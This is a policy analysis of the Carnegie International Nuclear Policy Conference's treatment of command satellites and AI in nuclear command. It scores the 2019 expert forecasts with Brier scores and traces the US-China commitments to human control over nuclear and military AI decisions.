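In April 2025 the conference returned to nuclear command systems, but only in a side session on changes to command satellites and how they might affect escalation in space. The Center for Space Policy Strategy organised the session. The centre is part of the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the American government on space programmes. Sam Wilson of the centre moderated, and the speakers were Peter Hays of George Washington University, Kaitlyn Johnson of the US Space Force, and Nivedita Raju of SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute.

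American command satellites provide missile warning, carry secure communications and detect nuclear explosions, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The Space-Based Infrared System provides the missile warning, and the Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites carry the communications. Both are small fleets of expensive spacecraft. Hays and Miniero (2024) argued in *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that the United States must commit enough money and attention to keep such systems effective as threats change.

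The side session's description in the Carnegie Endowment programme sets out two changes. For missile warning, the Pentagon is moving to large numbers of satellites in various orbits. This should lower the risk from losing a single satellite. If one warning satellite out of a hundred fails, officials have little reason to think they are losing their ability to detect missiles, and an enemy gains little by attacking just one.

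An enemy that still wanted to blind the United States could break into the ground network that collects the satellites' data, which may be easier than hitting a hundred satellites and harder to interpret. Or it could use a weapon that disables many satellites at once. The organisers of another 2025 panel noted that, according to American officials, Russia is developing a nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapon. A nuclear explosion in orbit would damage many countries' satellites and could be the first nuclear use of the war. Large fleets therefore make a small attack less dangerous, but they may also give a desperate government a reason to consider an extreme attack.

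The warning satellites would also remain dual-use, so China would still have a military reason to attack the system in a conventional war, but an attack would be much less likely to succeed.

The second change is that the Pentagon is putting nuclear messages on satellites largely separate from those that serve conventional forces, which it calls "disaggregating". These would be the first American strategic communications satellites not also designed for tactical missions. The plan departs from the general trend in 2019, which was towards combining nuclear and conventional systems. Wilson had already written about the change with Russell Rumbaugh in an article on the "reversal" of entanglement in space, which *The Space-Nuclear Nexus and the U.S. Private Sector* cites.

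Putting nuclear and conventional communications on separate satellites would let an enemy attack the conventional ones without accidentally cutting the nuclear ones. American officials who lost a conventional satellite would have less reason to suspect that the enemy was preparing a nuclear strike. Separation would also make it easier for an enemy to promise to leave nuclear satellites alone, because those satellites would no longer be helping American troops.

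But the loss of a satellite that carries only nuclear messages would be very hard to explain as part of a conventional campaign. If one failed during a war because of a technical fault or debris, officials might assume the worst. An enemy that wanted to disrupt nuclear orders would also know which satellites to attack. Separating nuclear from conventional satellites could also make war in space more likely, because a commander who hesitates to attack a shared satellite for fear of nuclear consequences might feel free to attack a purely conventional one. The benefits all depend on rivals believing that the separation is real, which they cannot easily check from the ground.

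On balance, separation still looks like an improvement. It makes matters worse if an adversary deliberately attacks nuclear communications or if a system happens to fail at a bad moment. But it helps when an ordinary military attack happens to hit a nuclear system, which seems more likely in a war between the United States and China. The gain depends on both changes reaching orbit, and the older shared satellites will remain in use during the transition. In the September 2025 War on the Rocks podcast episode *Modernizing Nuclear Command and Control in Space*, Wilson and Ankit Panda of Carnegie discussed whether the new designs can fix old problems.

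The side session's organisers also mentioned Russia, which is modernising its early-warning satellites, and China, which is developing its first. Chinese warning satellites could make Beijing less afraid of a surprise attack. They would also let Chinese leaders launch under attack, with the same short deadline and risk of false alarms that the 2022 panel had discussed for Washington and Moscow.

A main panel that year discussed President Trump's plan for a comprehensive missile defence of the United States, then called the American Iron Dome. The panel's organisers asked whether such a defence was feasible, how China and Russia might respond and whether Washington should ever negotiate over it. The plan is relevant to the command satellites because missile defence needs good tracking from space. Rivals that see more American warning satellites may think less about stability than about whether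 their own missiles would get through.

### AI in the 2025 programme

The printed descriptions of 2021 and 2022 do not mention AI. The 2025 programme mentions it once, only as a source of demand for electricity, in the description of a panel on the expected boom in nuclear power, "Fission Accomplished… Then What?" The organisers wrote that technology companies "looking to power AI and data centers" were becoming important supporters and funders of nuclear energy. They asked what this might mean for safety, inspections and the spread of technology that can also produce bomb material. Even a session for young professionals called "Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Energy" was about new reactors.

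The absence is odd because the American and Chinese leaders had affirmed human control over nuclear use only five months earlier, and Saltini's study of AI in nuclear decision-making had appeared in February. Carnegie was aware of the subject. In *Has the World Arrived in a New Nuclear Age?* (2025), its announcement of a public discussion that May, it asked what AI and other new technologies would mean for stability.

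One possible explanation is that AI had to compete with other subjects for a panel. The 2025 conference had twelve main panels, and the organisers had to cover the war in Ukraine, China's growing arsenal, Iran and a new American administration. They also gave no main panel to cyber attacks on command systems, which had one in 2019. The 2025 programme did not advertise AI as a nuclear risk, but it does not record what speakers said or what the audience asked, so AI may still have come up in the discussions on missile defence, limited nuclear war or space.

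### The plan for June 2027

The next conference will take place on June 7 and 8, 2027, at the Ronald Reagan Building in Washington. In October 2026, the Carnegie Endowment announced that it would cover subjects ranging "from AI to nuclear energy, space to missile defense". AI, listed first, had become much more prominent in public debate over the previous two years.

The announcement lists AI next to nuclear energy but gives no agenda or speakers, so it is unclear what kind of session will follow. The organisers could be thinking again of data centres and their demand for power, or equally of AI in early warning or decision support, or both. The other two subjects, space and missile defence, were already on the programme in 2025. A panel that joined them to AI would be easy to justify, since all three affect how much warning leaders get and how far they can trust it.

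Carnegie will hold the 2027 conference entirely in person. People could watch the 2025 conference online for free, so anyone who cannot afford the trip or get a visa will lose a way to follow the sessions live. Registration opens in mid-January.

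## Whether the conference brings officials and experts together

Officials and experts might come together at the conference in the fairly weak sense that both attend. They might also talk there with people from rival states, which is harder to arrange. Carnegie's Nuclear Policy Program has the more ambitious goal of using its network of experts to help reduce the danger of nuclear war. The published programmes show whether officials and experts attended and give a fair idea of who has spoken to whom on stage, but evidence of any effect on governments has to come from other sources.

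### Who has shared a stage

American and allied officials attend the conference and sit on panels with outside researchers. In 2022, for example, the US national intelligence officer for weapons of mass destruction discussed publicly available information about nuclear programmes with Jeffrey Lewis, an academic who studies proliferation in East Asia. The 2019 speakers also included diplomats from Mexico and Costa Rica, which have no nuclear weapons.

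The 2019 conference was the best of the recent editions for contact between rivals. The Carnegie Endowment programme paired Anatoly Antonov, Russia's ambassador in Washington and its former lead negotiator on New START, with James Miller, a former Pentagon policy chief. They were to discuss the future of arms control, including ways to manage cyber and anti-satellite threats to command systems. The panel on non-nuclear threats included Lu Yin of the Chinese military's National Defense University and Austin Long of the US Joint Staff.

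In 2021 the Russian speaker was more senior, but the two sides had less direct contact. Sergey Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, gave a keynote moderated by Rose Gottemoeller. Colin Kahl of the Pentagon gave another, moderated by someone from the Congressional Research Service. The two serving officials did not share a session, according to the Carnegie Endowment programme.

The Carnegie Endowment listed no Russian government official for the October 2022 conference, when Russia had been fighting in Ukraine for eight months. Other Russians still took part. Sergey Rogov of the Russian Academy of Sciences discussed European arms control with a NATO official, and Elena Chernenko of the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* moderated the panel on new delivery systems. That panel's speakers included Sun Xiangli, who worked at the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons, and Greg Weaver, who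 had handled strategic stability for the US Joint Staff.

No serving Russian or Chinese official spoke in 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment programme lists nobody from any institution in either country. Andrey Baklitskiy, who had represented a Moscow university in 2021, came from the UN's disarmament research institute. Tong Zhao, who had once worked at Carnegie's Beijing centre, now worked for Carnegie in Washington. Both could explain their countries' thinking, but neither had to defend it for a government or a state institute. There were few senior US officials either. The only serving US official among the keynote speakers was a nuclear power regulator, and the programme lists nobody then working at the State Department.

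A missing speaker may have declined, failed to get a visa or never been invited, and officials can attend without appearing on any list. Even so, the trend is clear enough. Serving Russian officials spoke in 2019 and 2021 but not after the invasion, when contact would have been especially useful. The Chinese speakers Lu and Sun worked for state institutions but did not make policy, unlike the foreign ministry official on the 1999 agenda. The conference seems to benefit from governments' willingness to talk more than it creates that willingness.

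### A test of the experts' forecasts

A gathering of experts might also be useful because the group knows more than any one member. The 2019 forecasting session allows a small test of this, because its six questions all had the same deadline, March 12, 2021. The Carnegie Endowment planned to compare the answers with what happened, but the 2021 programme lists no session that made that comparison.

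| Event | Panel average | Audience average | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty banning nuclear weapons enters into force | 51% | 30% | Yes |
| Iran leaves the 2015 nuclear deal or suspends obligations under it | 34% | 48% | Yes |
| North Korea resumes nuclear or intercontinental missile tests | 48% | 59% | No |
| The United States and Russia extend New START | 55% | 41% | Yes |
| The United States leaves NATO or gives notice | 9% | 14% | No |
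| The IAEA's board finds another case of noncompliance | 18% | 32% | No |

Iran began suspending its obligations under the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2019. The IAEA's board criticised Iran in June 2020 but did not formally find it in noncompliance. The ban treaty entered into force on January 22, 2021. North Korea tested shorter-range missiles in this period but did not resume intercontinental missile tests until 2022.

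The Brier score is a standard way to grade such forecasts. An event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. For each question, take the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, and square it. The score is the average of these squares:

B = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. For the ban treaty, the panel's squared error is (0.51 − 1)², or 0.24. Its other squared errors are 0.44, 0.23, 0.20, 0.01 and 0.03, so its score, the average of all six, is 0.19. The audience scored 0.26. Someone who answered 50 percent to every question would have scored 0.25, so the panel did better than that and the audience slightly worse.

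This result deserves little weight. The ban treaty came into force only seven weeks before the deadline. Had it come into force two months later, the panel and the audience would both have scored about 0.20. The two governments extended New START only two days before it was due to expire. If the ban treaty had been late and New START had also lapsed, the audience would have done better, scoring 0.17 to the panel's 0.21.

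The panelists also differed widely from one another. Yasuyoshi Komizo of the Hiroshima Peace Culture Foundation scored 0.12 and Laura Holgate of the Nuclear Threat Initiative scored 0.39, mainly because Komizo gave the ban treaty a 98 percent chance and Holgate gave it none. Komizo may have followed the treaty's progress more closely, or may have been hopeful and lucky, and six questions are too few to tell which. None of the questions concerned cyber attacks, satellites or AI, so the scores don't show how well this community foresees threats to command systems.

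### Smaller meetings on AI

Officials and experts have discussed AI in nuclear command at length, but mostly at other meetings. The Carnegie Endowment held one of these itself six months after the 2019 conference, a morning event that included a seventy-five-minute session on AI and nuclear risk with two researchers from SIPRI, one from CSIS and Toby Dalton of Carnegie's own nuclear programme. They were to explore why machine learning might become the focus of an arms race between nuclear-armed states. The agenda Carnegie published does not include any conclusions.

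CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025) contains a much fuller argument. The debate took place in January 2025, with a little over a hundred people in the room. Sarah Mineiro, who had worked at the Pentagon, defended the motion that the United States should rely more on AI to improve decision-making in its nuclear command system. Paul Scharre of CNAS opposed it. Heather Williams, who had spoken at the Carnegie conferences of 2019 and 2021, moderated.

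Mineiro's main argument was that the president would have more of the half hour left to think if software could work out sooner what the sensors had seen and where the missiles were going. AI already helped to process missile-warning signals, and Mineiro would have allowed it almost everywhere except in the automatic release of weapons.

Scharre replied that nobody has data from a nuclear war to train such a system on. It could therefore work well for years, win its operators' trust and then fail in the first real crisis. Scharre cited Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 received a warning of five American missiles and judged it false. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve many more, and he knew that the warning satellites were new and might not work properly. The example is less persuasive now, since a current model could probably reason the same way if given the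 same background. The lack of wartime data is harder to overcome, because no peacetime test can show how a system will behave in a nuclear attack.

By the end of the debate, Scharre and Mineiro were closer than the motion suggested. Scharre accepted software that spots mobile missile launchers in images, but not software that predicts a surprise attack. Mineiro did not want AI to take over planning a nuclear response, and conceded that if AI had contributed to a bad decision, investigators could not always trace who was responsible.

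A month later, thirty people, including staff from Congress and the executive branch, discussed the subject at a one-day unclassified workshop. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises their discussion. They saw little danger in using AI for maintenance and logistics, and more in using it to advise on nuclear decisions. They knew of no official American guidance for judging proposals that fell between the two. Much of the command system was too old to run modern AI, which gave the government time to write that guidance. Participants disagreed about Mineiro's argument. Some thought AI could give leaders longer to decide, while others feared that faster analysis would push them to decide faster. The Federation recommended first checking whether a change of doctrine or a simpler technology could give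 leaders the same extra time at less risk.

On April 10, 2025, eleven days before the Carnegie conference opened, sixty people met in Washington to work through four imagined futures with different amounts of AI and human oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025) lists among them the Pentagon's director for nuclear command systems, the head of the Air Force's nuclear command systems division, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir. Gottemoeller also took part, shortly before receiving Carnegie's award. Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, concluded that AI was likely to gradually enter many parts of nuclear command, even though the people who operate these systems distrusted the quality of the data and were reluctant to add AI.

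A Federation of American Scientists meeting in February 2026 drew more than sixty people, and Senator Edward Markey and Representative Don Bacon contributed their views. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Federation's account of the meeting, reports that participants did not agree on whether AI would make nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous overall, but did agree that the risk varied greatly with the use. They also said that policymakers did not understand current models well enough to write precise rules, and that developers knew too little about nuclear operations to foresee how their systems would behave there. One panelist defended the slowness of diplomacy through human channels because it can calm a crisis. Ankit Panda of Carnegie and Austin Long wrote background papers for the meeting, so it shares some contributors with the Carnegie conference even where the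 programmes differ.

At a small meeting, the organisers can choose who comes and keep them talking all day, whereas a Carnegie main panel is over in an hour. An officer who runs nuclear communications can ask an engineer what a model does when its data are bad. Imaginary scenarios let serving officials discuss weaknesses without revealing secrets about the real system. But outsiders depend on the organisers' summary, which rarely shows who disagreed with whom. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, paid for both of the Federation's meetings. The Institute for Security and Technology was judging its own workshop when it called it "unprecedented".

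The published accounts mention no Russian or Chinese officials, and the Federation's 2025 session on China relied on two academic specialists. These workshops introduced American officials to American engineers, which the Carnegie conference has not done for AI in nuclear command. In 2019, Carnegie had people working for rival armed forces on the same panel, which the workshops did not do.

### Where the promises of human control came from

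If the conference had influenced AI policy, the influence would most likely show in the affirmation of human control that Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024. Pranay Vaddi, who was in charge of arms control at the National Security Council, and Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy at the White House, describe the affirmation's origins in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast conversation.

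They trace the idea to the National Security Commission on AI, an American advisory body that in 2021 recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire proposed a public commitment that year and remembers Pentagon colleagues finding the idea strange. The commitment made it into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main statement of American nuclear policy, partly because those colleagues had more pressing things to argue about. Britain and France adopted versions of it the same year. American diplomats then spent about two years seeking a similar commitment from China and got a shorter, narrower sentence. Vaddi was pleased with it but said, "I wouldn't call it an agreement".

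Neither of them mentions the Carnegie conference. Vaddi recalls that think tanks and academics had been discussing AI for several years before the review, and he co-wrote the Carnegie report on arms control with Acton. The wider community of experts may well have influenced the policy, and some of its members later went into government, but this does not show that a conference session changed anyone's mind. The one clear link between the conference and the review came after the policy had been set. The Pentagon published the review on October 27, 2022, the day the conference opened, and officials from the Pentagon and the nuclear weapons agency joined a panel to discuss it.

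The two governments went further in May 2026, though not specifically on nuclear command, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The term "strategic stability" suggests nuclear weapons to an arms control specialist, but Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) interprets the phrase as at least as much about politics and economics.

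The September summit in Washington had more practical results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Such a channel could help if, for example, a malfunctioning program looked like a deliberate cyber attack. But the list contains no promise about AI in nuclear command. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in working groups that might keep disputes from escalating.

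In November, after the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement is much broader than the 2024 sentence, which covered only nuclear use. It may also be weaker, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

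None of these accounts credits the conference. The timing doesn't suggest a link either, since the 2024 statement came two years after one conference and the 2026 commitments came more than a year after the next. Such influence is hard to document, because a hallway conversation would leave no record, but no one has yet published evidence that the conference changed policy on AI and nuclear weapons.

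### Whether AI belongs in high-level nuclear talks

Rand (2024) argued for caution about having nuclear diplomats discuss AI. The Carnegie commentary, *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, followed a preparatory meeting for the next review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where many people had wanted more talks on AI. They hoped that a shared interest in avoiding its dangers might get governments cooperating again when they agreed on little else. Some observers also wanted the treaty's five recognised nuclear-weapon states to issue a joint statement on human responsibility for nuclear decisions.

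Rand feared that AI would instead be drawn into existing disputes. Russia had already refused arms control talks with the United States because of the war in Ukraine. In the same way, a government might refuse to discuss AI in its command system until it received a concession on an unrelated weapon. Vague talk about revolutionary technology could also encourage an arms race, since each side might assume that the other was ahead. Diplomats who know nuclear policy well may also know little about AI, and this gap matters most in closed meetings that technical experts cannot attend. Vaddi has since told ChinaTalk that many nuclear specialists, Vaddi included, could not keep up with McGuire on what AI can do.

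Rand preferred separate meetings with technical experts on a narrow subject. The experts could start with something less contentious than nuclear command, such as using AI to analyse satellite images when checking treaty compliance, and pass their findings to the diplomats later. Rand's model was the international group of experts on autonomous weapons, which is not an encouraging example because, as Rand acknowledged, the group had failed to agree even on definitions.

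Three months after the article appeared, Biden and Xi made their statement on the subject Rand had thought too difficult to start with. This counts against a strict reading of the argument, since two leaders can evidently agree on a sentence about AI without first settling their other disputes. But they agreed bilaterally, not in a treaty forum with nearly two hundred members, and the sentence is about as vague as Rand would have predicted. The dialogue the two governments agreed to in September 2026 is closer to what Rand had in mind because it is a separate channel for AI. It could take up nuclear command once the participants share a vocabulary, although neither government has announced that it will.

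The danger of linkage hardly applies to the Carnegie conference, because nobody negotiates there, but the other two problems do. An hour on "AI and nuclear weapons" with a panel of arms control specialists could easily produce the loose talk that Rand warned about. A session in 2027 would be more likely to avoid this if it focused on a single use, such as software that helps officers judge whether a missile warning is real, and included someone who builds such systems.
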